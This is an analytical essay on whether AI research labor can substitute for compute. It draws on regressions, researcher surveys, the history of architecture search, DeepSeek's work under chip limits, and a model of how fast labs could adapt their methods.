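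More realistic surrogates cost much more to run. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project, plans tasks that use between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per run, or 145 to 520 times TasteVal's budget. At the GPU price Jaffe and Sherburn assume, one run would cost about $15,000 to $52,000.

A simulator that predicts results from past experiments has a similar problem, because researchers still need large runs to check its predictions about large models. It would be least reliable for unfamiliar architectures, where a good prediction would save the most compute.

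### Which questions small runs can answer

Small experiments work best when the answer is the same at every size or changes smoothly with size. Such cases include finding bugs, tuning learning rates, and testing many changes to activation functions, normalization and optimizers. Labor can replace a lot of compute in these cases, because careful researchers can design a series of small runs that makes most of the large ones unnecessary.

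When the benefit of a change grows with scale, as it did for the transformer, small runs can show that the change is worth pursuing but can't reliably show how large the benefit will be at scale. If a decision depends on the size of the benefit, for example when a lab must choose between two promising architectures that can't be combined, the lab needs a larger run.

Some questions can't be answered with small experiments. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, a small model that never solves a hard problem has no successes to learn from, so every training method looks equally useless. A larger model might succeed once in a hundred attempts, which is enough to compare methods. Gundlach and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their study and note that it may bring further gains that depend on scale. Small runs also can't reveal faults that appear only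 when thousands of chips work together, or confirm that a collection of changes still helps at full size.

The elasticity between labor and compute therefore depends on what a lab is working on. A lab tuning a familiar architecture could use far more labor and far less compute, but a lab developing reinforcement learning for its most capable model could not, at least with these methods.

### A one-time saving or a continuing trade

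Adopting any of these techniques saves compute only once, since a lab that has switched from testing 1,024 ideas in full runs to stopping most of them early can't make the same switch again. But the technique may let the lab keep substituting labor for compute afterward, because testing each further idea takes so little compute. How long that lasts depends on how small a run can be while still being informative. If researchers can keep finding informative tests that are ten times smaller, a lab can keep testing ten times as many ideas with the same chips. If the smallest useful test stays at 1% of a large run, the lab will eventually lack the compute to test extra ideas right away.

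Predictors may also go out of date. *Research is exploration* argues that research taste comes from experience with experiments and loses value as research moves beyond that experience. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in 2021, reached only 53.7% after training on the same pairs as GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a weaker model, so outdated knowledge may not fully explain its low score. But if predictors do go out of date, labs will have to keep running new experiments to keep them accurate, however much labor they have.

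The best evidence of a continuing gain comes from TasteVal, where compute efficiency has doubled about every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the value of a unit of experimental compute by about 16%. In a fully automated lab, this gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration across most of the range of assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider. It would not be enough if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments. The calculation also depends on efficiency improving as fast in frontier research as on tasks that fit on one chip, which the evidence on scale gives reason to doubt.

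Those gains come from better AI researchers rather than more of them, so in the growth equation they raise the efficiency of experiments, h, and leave σ unchanged. TasteVal's closest test of the effect of more labor made Opus 5.0 think longer. Its efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across four settings, but going from the third setting to the fourth added only as much as 1.4 months of progress in models. So far, there is good evidence that labs can save compute by improving their AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that they can keep saving it by adding more of the same ones.

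## What spending, hiring and researchers' own estimates reveal

Benchmarks test how well an AI model uses a small amount of compute, but they don't show how companies trade researchers against chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer this from what four AI companies bought. They estimated the elasticity, σ, at 2.58 for raw compute and −0.10 for near-frontier experiments. The estimates differ because the two calculations account differently for the growth of training runs.

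### Compute per employee at four companies

Whitfill and Wu collected annual data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, giving them 27 company-years, 11 of them from DeepMind. Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts where they could and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Their price of compute is the rental price of the GPUs each company was probably using.

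They then took logarithms of the rule for a cost-minimizing lab:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, which stands in for research labor because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. Each company has its own constant, so permanent differences between companies don't affect the result. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by 2.58%. Labs therefore spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which is what we would expect if labor and compute are substitutes.

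The second version replaces compute with near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T, where T is training compute. Each experiment costs rT/x, so it gets more expensive as training runs grow, even if chips are getting cheaper. The lab's rule becomes

E/H = [α/(1 − α) · w/(rT/x)]^σ

Taking logarithms and writing E in terms of K gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The second equation adds only the term with T, but this reverses the result. Growth in compute per employee no longer has to come entirely from cheaper compute, because larger training runs can explain it instead. If σ were zero, compute per employee would grow exactly in proportion to T for a given number of experiments per employee, regardless of prices. Training compute explains the data so well that the coefficient on prices falls to −0.10, which is effectively zero. Labs spent more on experiments even as each one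 got more expensive, which suggests that labor and near-frontier experiments are complements.

### The missing data on experiments

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

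The assumption also puts ln T on both sides of the second equation, because if K = T/3, then ln(K/H) is ln T − ln H minus a constant. This helps the regression explain 98% of the variation, but once ln T cancels, it only relates headcount to prices and training compute. The −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 0.1% more employees when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. It doesn't measure how many experiments they ran.

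A σ of zero also conflicts with the headcounts. It would mean that each near-frontier experiment needs a fixed number of researchers, so with a constant number of experiments, headcount should not have changed. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. The regression can fail to reflect this conflict because it estimates the coefficients on prices and training compute separately, although in theory they must sum to one.

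As a rough calculation, suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, wages are flat and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year. A near-frontier experiment then becomes about 3.5 times as expensive each year. If the number of experiments stays constant and headcount grows 2.5-fold a year, the theory gives σ = ln 2.5 / ln 3.5, or about 0.7. Headcount growth of two- to threefold gives roughly 0.55 to 0.9. Labor and near-frontier experiments would still be complements, but much weaker ones than the regression suggests. The calculation could overstate σ if companies were mostly hiring salespeople and product staff.

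Josh You of Epoch AI compared OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024 with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind models it released between April 2024 and March 2025. Epoch AI later summarized the result as about $500 million for final runs out of roughly $5 billion in research and development compute, so spending on everything else would be nine times as large as spending on final runs. It would be only a third as large if the $3 billion reported for "compute to train models" all went to final runs and the $1 billion reported for "research compute amortization" covered everything else. The two ratios may not measure the same thing, and Epoch AI notes that it isn't entirely clear what the reported split means.

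If the paper's figures for research compute were 27 times too low in every year, σ would be unaffected, because the error would only change the constant. Whitfill made this point to a commenter who had calculated that the amount of research compute the paper attributed to OpenAI would cost only about $30 million, although the company had spent at least $1 billion. The estimate of σ is wrong only if the ratio of research to training compute changed along with prices or training compute.

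If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute and the ratio of research to training compute also rose tenfold, the raw-compute estimate would be 3.58 instead of 2.58. If the ratio instead fell threefold, the estimate would be 2.1. The estimate would drop to one only if the ratio fell 38-fold, so this error alone probably didn't make complements look like substitutes.

The near-frontier estimate is more fragile because it is sensitive to the number of experiments, which depends on the ratio of research to training compute. In the rough calculation above, σ would rise to about 0.9 if the number of experiments fell by 20% a year, since labs would be hiring more people and running fewer experiments as experiments got more expensive. If the number grew by 20% a year, σ would be about 0.6. Davidson guesses that near-frontier experiments have become slightly scarcer, which would imply a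 somewhat higher σ. The ratio of research to training compute can also change quickly. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on compute was growing fast.

### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
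|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the estimates of σ include 0.89 and 2.58, which are on opposite sides of one. The estimate depends heavily on how fast compute got cheaper. If its price fell faster than rental rates suggest, the same growth in compute per employee was a response to a larger price change, and σ is lower.

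The standard errors in the table also don't account for uncertainty about the data. When Whitfill and Wu include it, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. A σ of 0.7 between labor and near-frontier experiments is then just within two standard errors of the estimate of −0.10.

Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on prices. This test doesn't work well here because they calculated research compute from training compute. An unusually large training run therefore raises both sides of the equation, and the coefficient could change even if the raw-compute version were right.

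### What the data can say about a changing elasticity

Each regression assumes a single σ for the whole period. Chance could explain the drop from 2.58 to 1.49 in the years since 2020, so it doesn't establish that the elasticity fell. The later estimate uses only 16 company-years and has a large standard error.

Annual data also mix short-run and long-run responses. A company can rent more GPUs within months of a price cut but may take years to redesign its research around them. Over a decade of falling prices, the regression mostly reflects trends, which include some of this redesign. But a company that faces a new price every year may never finish adjusting, so the estimate is neither the short-run nor the long-run elasticity.

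Whitfill accepted that rapid hiring can bring extra costs and that large buyers may get discounts on chips. Either could bias the estimate of σ if it changed over time. Hiring also takes time, so a company that can't find enough good researchers might buy more chips instead, even if it would prefer to hire researchers at the going wage.

One commenter's guesses about Anthropic suggest that this problem could be large. He thought that doubling its researchers would raise output by about 50%, and doubling its GPUs by only 18%. If he was right, a company minimizing its costs would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute, but he estimated that Anthropic's spending on researchers is about a quarter of its spending on compute. Either his guesses are far off or the company isn't choosing inputs the way the regression assumes.

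Automation would also reverse the trend in these data. By Greenblatt's figures, compute per researcher has grown by about 4.5 orders of magnitude since 2012. Multiplying labor by 900 while the number of chips stays fixed would undo about three of those orders of magnitude, returning labs to a raw ratio of compute to researchers that they have had before. But at that time labs were training much smaller models, and all their researchers were human.

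AI systems that do research would also make future data harder to interpret. Their cost is mostly the cost of running them on chips, so cheaper chips would make AI labor and experiments cheaper together. Their relative price would change only when the AI systems needed more or less compute to run. The main source of price variation in Whitfill and Wu's regression would largely disappear.

### Earlier estimates from research results

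Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated σ from research results instead of prices. For 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, they compared each model's improvement over earlier models with the compute that went into it and the "human capital" of its authors, which a neural network inferred from their publication records. In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with about 0.28 to 0.30%. Their full set of estimates implies that a cost-minimizing lab would spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on compute.

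Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether σ equals one by adding a term for the squared difference between the logarithms of human capital and compute. The term's coefficient should be zero if σ is one, negative if the inputs are complements and positive if they are substitutes. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around one.

This test requires very precise measurement, because a σ of 0.71 would change the coefficient in the combined data by less than 0.01. Human capital has no natural unit, as the paper acknowledges, and measuring it on a different scale could create or remove that much curvature. The compute figures also cover only the training of the published model, not the experiments that led to it. The study is therefore better evidence on whether a better team can make up for a smaller training run than on whether labor can replace experiments.

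Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is one rather than estimating it. They give compute a weight of 0.20, based on payrolls at US research organizations. The model explains why AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. But machine learning benchmarks improved much faster than that, and the paper doesn't test whether another σ would fit better.

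These compute weights are lower than the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use for frontier labs. The comparison is weak evidence about σ because the figures describe very different organizations. If they described the same organizations over time, the increase would suggest a σ above one, since compute was getting cheaper.

### Asking researchers about more or less compute

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, reports two informal polls about compute. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median was toward the high end of a range from 1.2 to 2 times. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times. With a tenth of their compute, the six expected to work at 0.6 times their current speed.

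If research has constant returns to scale, the effect of reducing compute can be used to calculate the effect of adding labor. A lab with today's labor and a tenth of today's compute runs at 0.6 times today's pace. Multiplying both inputs by ten would give it ten times today's labor and the same compute as today, and it would run at six times today's pace.

The two answers also give an estimate of σ. If σ were one, ten times the compute would help by the same factor as a tenth of the compute would hurt, so the first answer should have been 1.67. The researchers' answer of 1.18 implies complements, and a CES function with σ = 0.63 and a compute weight of 0.12 matches both answers:

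| Change | Researchers' median | Prediction with σ = 1 | Prediction with σ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute | 0.6 times today's pace | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Ten times the compute | 1.18 times | 1.67 times | 1.18 times |
| A hundredth of the compute | Not asked | 0.36 times | 0.19 times |
| 900 times the labor | Not asked | 199 times | 30 times |

This doesn't show that σ is fixed. Two answers are just enough to determine σ and the weight, so a CES function can fit them even if the true elasticity changes. A third question, such as the one about a hundredth of the compute, would test this. The Twitter poll is also compatible with σ = 1. Since both polls asked people about their own research, respondents probably had their current methods in mind and assumed that everyone else's compute would stay the same.

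Kokotajlo and Lifland thought frontier research would slow more if it lost compute, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 and guessed that with a thirtieth of the compute, progress would run at 0.22 of its normal pace. Researchers thinking 30 times faster would then make progress about 7 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would add another factor of 3, for about 20 times today's pace. A Cobb–Douglas function fitted to their 0.4 would give 60 times. The lower total could reflect complementarity between labor and compute, or parallel researchers duplicating each other's work.

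### Asking about more or better researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five current or former researchers at frontier companies about the scenario with 900 times the labor, but with compute still growing at its usual rate. The interviewers first asked each researcher how this would have changed a project they had worked on. The researchers expected experiments to be a bottleneck, but also thought AI labor could learn more from each experiment.

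Five researchers' estimates of the overall pace of progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times today's, with a geometric mean of about 5. If software and hardware each account for half of current progress and hardware's contribution stays the same, software progress must be 9 times faster for the overall pace to be 5 times today's. With equal weights on labor and compute, that implies a σ of about 0.81. The lowest estimate implies 0.5 and the highest 1.05, which covers most of the range in dispute.

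The same researchers also estimated the separate gains from better debugging, smaller experiments and other changes. The product of these gains averaged 14 times instead of 5, which implies a σ of 0.98. Asking the question differently therefore moved the result roughly from a low ceiling to almost no ceiling.

The survey that compared a company of top researchers with one of median researchers also asked about research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The median answer was a 3.25-fold difference in speed from taste, compared with 6.25-fold overall. On a logarithmic scale, taste accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, so most of the expected gain would come from learning more from each experiment.

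METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 skilled general forecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers. This question doesn't separate labor from compute, so a forecaster could expect a large acceleration either because σ is high or because chips will keep getting more plentiful.

People may also be poor judges of such hypotheticals. In an early 2025 study, participants overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt the answers in its own survey of 349 technical workers. METR's staff, who probably knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in that survey. The polls about compute ask people to imagine a much larger change, which few of them have experienced.

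*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier takeoff forecast, uses a CES function for the rate at which a lab gets through experiments. It relies on survey estimates of what human researchers could do with ten times the compute or with unlimited labor. The unlimited-labor estimate directly gives the ceiling on what adding labor can achieve. But the model assumes that the elasticity σ is constant between today's labor and that ceiling, and the survey answers can't be used to test this assumption.

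Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ is one, the product of the first two multipliers should equal the third. If labor and compute are complements, the product should be smaller. But answers about doublings reveal very little about σ. With equal weights and constant returns, twice the researchers would speed up progress 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.38-fold at σ = 0.71. With 30 times the researchers, the speedups would be 5.5-fold and 3.2-fold, which are much easier to tell apart, but few managers have any experience of a change that large.

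## How research practice changed as compute became cheap

For decades compute has been getting cheaper relative to researchers' time, and AI researchers have responded by handing more and more of their work to computers.

### From designing features to planning large runs

Until about 2012, people who built image-recognition systems designed the features by hand. A feature is a formula that turns part of an image into numbers a simple classifier can use. Two well-known sets, SIFT (1999) and HOG (2005), describe the directions of edges. After AlexNet learned its features from data in 2012, researchers turned to designing the networks that learn them. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes this as a shift from designing features to designing architectures. By then, many researchers were also using automated search to choose settings such as the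 learning rate, using methods from around 2011.

Research then shifted toward fewer, larger training runs. Douglas and Verstyuk cite estimates that the training compute of milestone models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. In late 2015, some developers began training models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the earlier trend. Scaling laws, published from 2020 on, let labs use a series of small runs to plan a large one. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, a rough sign of how much computing was moving to AI.

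*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes a 2019 essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, but that breakthroughs more often came from simple algorithms that could use more compute.

In all of these cases, compute replaced labor. At a given mix of inputs, σ is the same whichever input replaces the other, but automation would move labs back toward mixes with much more labor per chip. The labor-heavy methods of the past wouldn't help them much there, so they would need new ones. AlexNet beat hand-designed features with only two GPUs, so even a lab short of chips would do better with learned features.

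### Neural architecture search

Zoph and Le automated the design of neural networks. A controller network proposed an architecture, a GPU trained it on CIFAR-10 (a set of small labeled images), and the resulting accuracy served as the reward for improving the controller. The two researchers trained 12,800 networks this way, using 800 GPUs at once. The best network misclassified 3.65% of test images, while DenseNet, which people had designed, misclassified 3.46% with fewer parameters.

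*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. (A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks.) Zoph and colleagues reduced the compute to 2,000 GPU-days by searching for a small building block instead of a whole network. They then stacked copies of the block to make a network for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where it beat the best human designs by 1.2 percentage points.

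The largest reduction in compute came in 2018. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) observed that architecture search used most of its compute to train each candidate from scratch, then measured its accuracy and discarded the weights. In their method, ENAS, every candidate is part of one large network and uses its weights, so a new candidate needs almost no training. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) replaced trial and error with gradient descent. Their network blends all the possible operations at each point, adjusts the blend as it learns, and keeps the strongest operations at the end.

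| Method | Year | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 2016 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet (building blocks) | 2017 | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS (shared weights) | 2018 | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS (gradient descent) | 2018 | 4 | 2.76% |
| PC-DARTS (a cheaper DARTS) | 2019 | 0.1 | 2.57% |

The last row comes from a comparison in *IS-DARTS* (2023). The error in the first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because the later methods also used a training trick that alone cut NASNet's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. Faster GPUs also account for some of the fall in GPU time.

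Even so, a few researchers cut the compute for this task by more than four orders of magnitude in 15 months. A shortage of compute wasn't obviously the reason, since Zoph and Le, who had 800 GPUs, also coauthored ENAS. Part of the saving only removed waste that automation had introduced, because DenseNet's designers presumably didn't train 12,800 networks to arrive at their design.

These ideas also raised the efficiency of experiments, h, for everyone who used them afterward, so they are weak evidence about σ. Putting more effort into choosing candidates, which would be closer to substitution, helped much less. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked candidates at random, stopped the weak ones early, and reached an error of 2.85%, slightly better than ENAS but worse than DARTS. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight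 sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found that efficient search could substantially outperform random search on some larger, more realistic tasks.

The savings soon reached a limit. After the search, Liu and colleagues still needed 1.5 GPU-days to train the chosen network from scratch. Once a search takes only 0.1 GPU-days, cutting that tenfold saves almost nothing, because training the chosen network takes nearly all the remaining compute.

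### What researchers can discover with few chips

University researchers usually have far fewer chips than AI companies, but they have contributed a good deal to frontier models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. RMSNorm, a way of keeping a network's internal values in a stable range, came from the University of Edinburgh and took about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, equivalent to 38 hours on one H100 at full speed. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step of the transformer, came mainly from Stanford and took about a week by the same measure. The experiments in Google's original transformer paper would take 11 hours.

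Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers can show mathematically that the model will come out the same without training one to check. For these, labor replaces large training runs almost completely. Some still need many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many GPUs, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

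If only near-frontier experiments counted, the compute behind each innovation should have grown as fast as the compute used in training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year. In Barnett's figures, it grew 2.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Over ten years at these rates, the compute behind a typical innovation would fall about 300-fold relative to the largest training runs.

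This is fairly good evidence that people can discover new methods without near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that they can confirm them that way. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, so the count leaves out failed attempts and many of the later, larger runs in which other people checked that the method still worked.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had AI agents design alternatives to DeltaNet, a type of language model that handles long texts with less compute than a transformer. The agents tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The group retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, where 105 set new records under the group's own evaluation, and trained the best five at 1.3 billion.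 The 20-million-parameter tests took about 10,000 GPU-hours, half of the project's total, so confirming a few of the results probably took about as much compute as finding all of them.

Most of the small-scale winners that the group retested held up at 17 times the size. But the best five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and by only 0.29 points on new ones. The number of record-setting designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments. The supply of ideas wasn't running out, so more compute would have produced more discoveries.

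Other researchers with little compute have had similar experiences with AI agents. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two AI models designed experiments for a system that detects collisions in dashcam video. After 50 trials they reached a precision score of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about 100 experiments on image models. Its designs improved quickly, then stopped improving for dozens of experiments until the researchers gave it more kinds of action. Its final design was strong on small benchmarks but fell short of the best models on ImageNet. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that got up to 2.4 times as much from its experiments by stopping weak ones early, and predicts that compute will replace researchers' time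 as the limit on discovery.

### DeepSeek under export controls

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known case of a skilled team with restricted access to chips. DeepSeek (2024) trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia gave slower chip-to-chip links to comply with US export controls. The final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices. Llama 3.1, a comparable or slightly weaker model, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

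Most of this elevenfold difference arises because V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion, eleven times as many. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A mixture of experts normally loses much of this advantage when its parts sit on different chips and have to exchange data, especially over slow links. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which nobody had publicly shown to work for such a large model. They never had to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint, so they wasted little compute.

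DeepSeek's skilled labor saved a great deal of compute in the final run. The savings on experiments are unknown because the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and ablations. If the final run took the same share of research and development compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's total research and development compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. Whitfill and Wu include DeepSeek in their regressions, but with only two years of data.

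DeepSeek still needed large runs to test its ideas. It had first tried two of V3's main components in V2, the previous model, which had 236 billion parameters. For V4, DeepSeek (2026) adopted hyper-connections, a recent way of passing information between layers, but training often became unstable when many layers were stacked. Its researchers solved this with a mathematical constraint that keeps signals from growing as they pass through the network. They also found two tricks that prevent other instabilities, but don't yet understand why they work. To reduce risk, they kept many components that had already passed early tests, even though this made the design complicated. A lab that could afford more large runs might have found out which of these components it could drop.

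DeepSeek mostly cites compute when explaining what holds it back. Its chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge to having had less training compute than its leading competitors, and the company planned to fix this with more compute. The paper also credits a larger compute budget for matching GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. Almost any lab would like more chips, whatever σ is, so these statements are weak evidence of a low elasticity. However, they show that DeepSeek's researchers didn't expect better ideas to close the knowledge gap.

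DeepSeek released V4 about a year and a half after V3. The largest version of V4 took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, judging by active parameters and training tokens. At the usual growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, compute would have grown 8- to 11-fold in that time. Yet by DeepSeek's estimate, V4 was only three to six months behind the best models at reasoning. V4 also needs about a quarter as many operations per token as V3.2 on very long texts, so the same chips could run more AI systems doing research.

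### Whether DeepSeek borrowed its progress

The main objection to this example is that DeepSeek could use what others had learned with far more compute. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for V3, DeepSeek developed only five, and that count may overstate its share, because companies tend to cite their own work. Google researchers had developed mixture of experts for language models years earlier. V4's optimizer, Muon, also came from outside the company, and another team had already shown that it works for large language models.

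Many of the borrowed ideas took little compute to discover, and some came from universities, so they don't all depend on labs with huge numbers of chips. But DeepSeek could also learn which ideas had worked in large-scale tests elsewhere. If most ideas fail at that scale, knowing which ones worked could save more compute than the ideas themselves save.

Suppose a lab has a tenth of a leading lab's experimental compute. With equal weights and σ = 1, it could progress just as fast if it had ten times the research labor. With σ = 0.71, it could never exceed 57% of the leader's pace, however many people it hired. A lab that stays three to six months behind the leaders is progressing at their pace, but this doesn't rule out the lower value, because a lab that copies what works can stay a fixed distance behind at any σ.

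DeepSeek's record shows that a skilled team can adapt published methods to scarce chips within a year or two. It would be better evidence that research labor can substitute for compute if the company had overtaken labs with more compute, or if its own inventions accounted for most of its gains. A leading lab with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would have to do more than adapt published methods, because no one ahead of it would have tested the ideas first.

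## Whether research methods can change fast enough

DeepSeek's engineers adapted published methods to scarce chips within a year or two. If a lab's AI workforce grows tenfold in that time, its new methods will suit a much smaller workforce than it has by then. A high long-run elasticity therefore helps a lab only if it adapts its methods while its AI labor is still growing.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI research is fully automated, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, even at today's rate of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

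### What a redesign involves

To make good use of abundant labor, a lab has to invent methods that need less compute, check that they work, build tools for them and reorganize its work around them.

Inventing methods is mostly thinking and building tools is mostly coding, so AI researchers who think 30 times faster than people could do a month of either in a day. Exceptions include software that coordinates thousands of chips, which a lab has to test on that many chips.

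Reorganizing could also be quick, since a lab can give all its AI researchers new instructions at once. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI's rapid shift of research compute toward coding inference also suggests that labs can change within months who does the work. Neither example shows that the work now needs less compute. People might also slow the reorganization down. Forethought's simulations of an explosion assume that nobody pauses the work to understand new developments, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks.

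Checking that a method works can depend on training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can currently take three months or more. Suppose a redesign would take people a year, with eight months of thinking, coding and reorganizing and four months of waiting for runs to finish. Researchers who think 30 times faster would finish the eight months of work in about eight days, but the whole redesign would still take more than four months. Even if that work took no time, the redesign would be only three times faster.

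A lab can shorten a run by giving it more chips. If a three-month run uses a tenth of the lab's chips, using all of them might cut it to nine days, provided the work can be spread over that many. But every other experiment would have to stop in the meantime.

Many checks don't need a long training run. For those that do, Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways to avoid or shorten it. A lab could keep improving the same model through post-training instead of training a new one, or it could train more efficiently to reach a given level of capability sooner. They consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

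### How much a delay costs

The function that Jones proposed for an economy that is still adapting can be used to estimate the cost of slow adaptation. As before, L is the lab's labor, L\* is the amount of labor that its methods suit, ρ is −0.4, and labor and compute have equal weights. Compute stays fixed and labor grows tenfold a year. The methods catch up at a steady rate:

d(ln L\*)/dt = δ · (ln L − ln L\*)

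Here δ equals ln 2 divided by the half-life, the time it would take to close half the gap (on a log scale) if labor stopped growing. The table shows the pace of research relative to today's.

| Time | Instant adaptation | Six-month half-life | Three-year half-life | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 3.2 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times | 2.4 times |
| After 3 years | 32 times | 28 times | 11 times | 4.9 times |
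| After 5 years | 316 times | 276 times | 50 times | 5.5 times |
| Eventual shortfall | none | 13% | 96% | approaches 100% |

The gap between L and L\* eventually stops growing, because the methods catch up faster when they are further behind. With a six-month half-life, the lab ends up using methods suited to the workforce it had about nine months earlier, and research runs 13% slower than it would with fully adapted methods. With a three-year half-life, the methods are suited to the workforce it had more than four years earlier, when it had about 21,000 times less labor, and research runs 96% slower.

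In both cases the pace eventually grows 3.2-fold a year, the same rate as with a Cobb–Douglas function. Someone who looked only at growth rates would therefore conclude the elasticity was one, even for the lab that had lost 96% of its potential output.

The shortfall depends on how fast labor grows relative to how fast methods adapt. If labor grew 100-fold a year, the shortfall with a six-month half-life would be 40% instead of 13%. If it grew 100-fold over seven decades, as the American research workforce did, the shortfall would be less than 1% even with a three-year half-life. Long-run data from slowly changing economies are therefore poor evidence about how well a lab would cope with a sudden abundance of labor.

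In a software intelligence explosion, labor growth would accelerate, so the gap would keep widening. Slow adaptation would also hold back that acceleration, since AI labor grows only as fast as research improves the software. With Jones's function in Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, progress accelerates under the same condition as with instant adaptation (φ > 0.5 if λ = 1 and the weights are equal). But progress no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Instead, the logarithm of the AI workforce eventually grows exponentially, by a factor of eight a year if φ is 0.8 and the half-life is six months.

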